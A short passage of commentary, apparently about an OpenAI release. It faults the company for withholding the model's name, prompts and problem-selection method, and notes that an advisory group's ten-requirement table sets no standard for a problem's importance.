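OpenAI knew the model's name, the prompts and how it had picked the problems, and could have published them in very little time, so speed doesn't explain why they were missing. It may have had commercial reasons to keep them private, but leaving them out weakens the release as evidence about the model.

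The table omits importance because the advisory group sets no rule for it. A company could meet all ten requirements with a problem nobody cared about and still announce a breakthrough. The fifth item comes closest to such a rule, since someone has to decide which failures were "of comparable difficulty".
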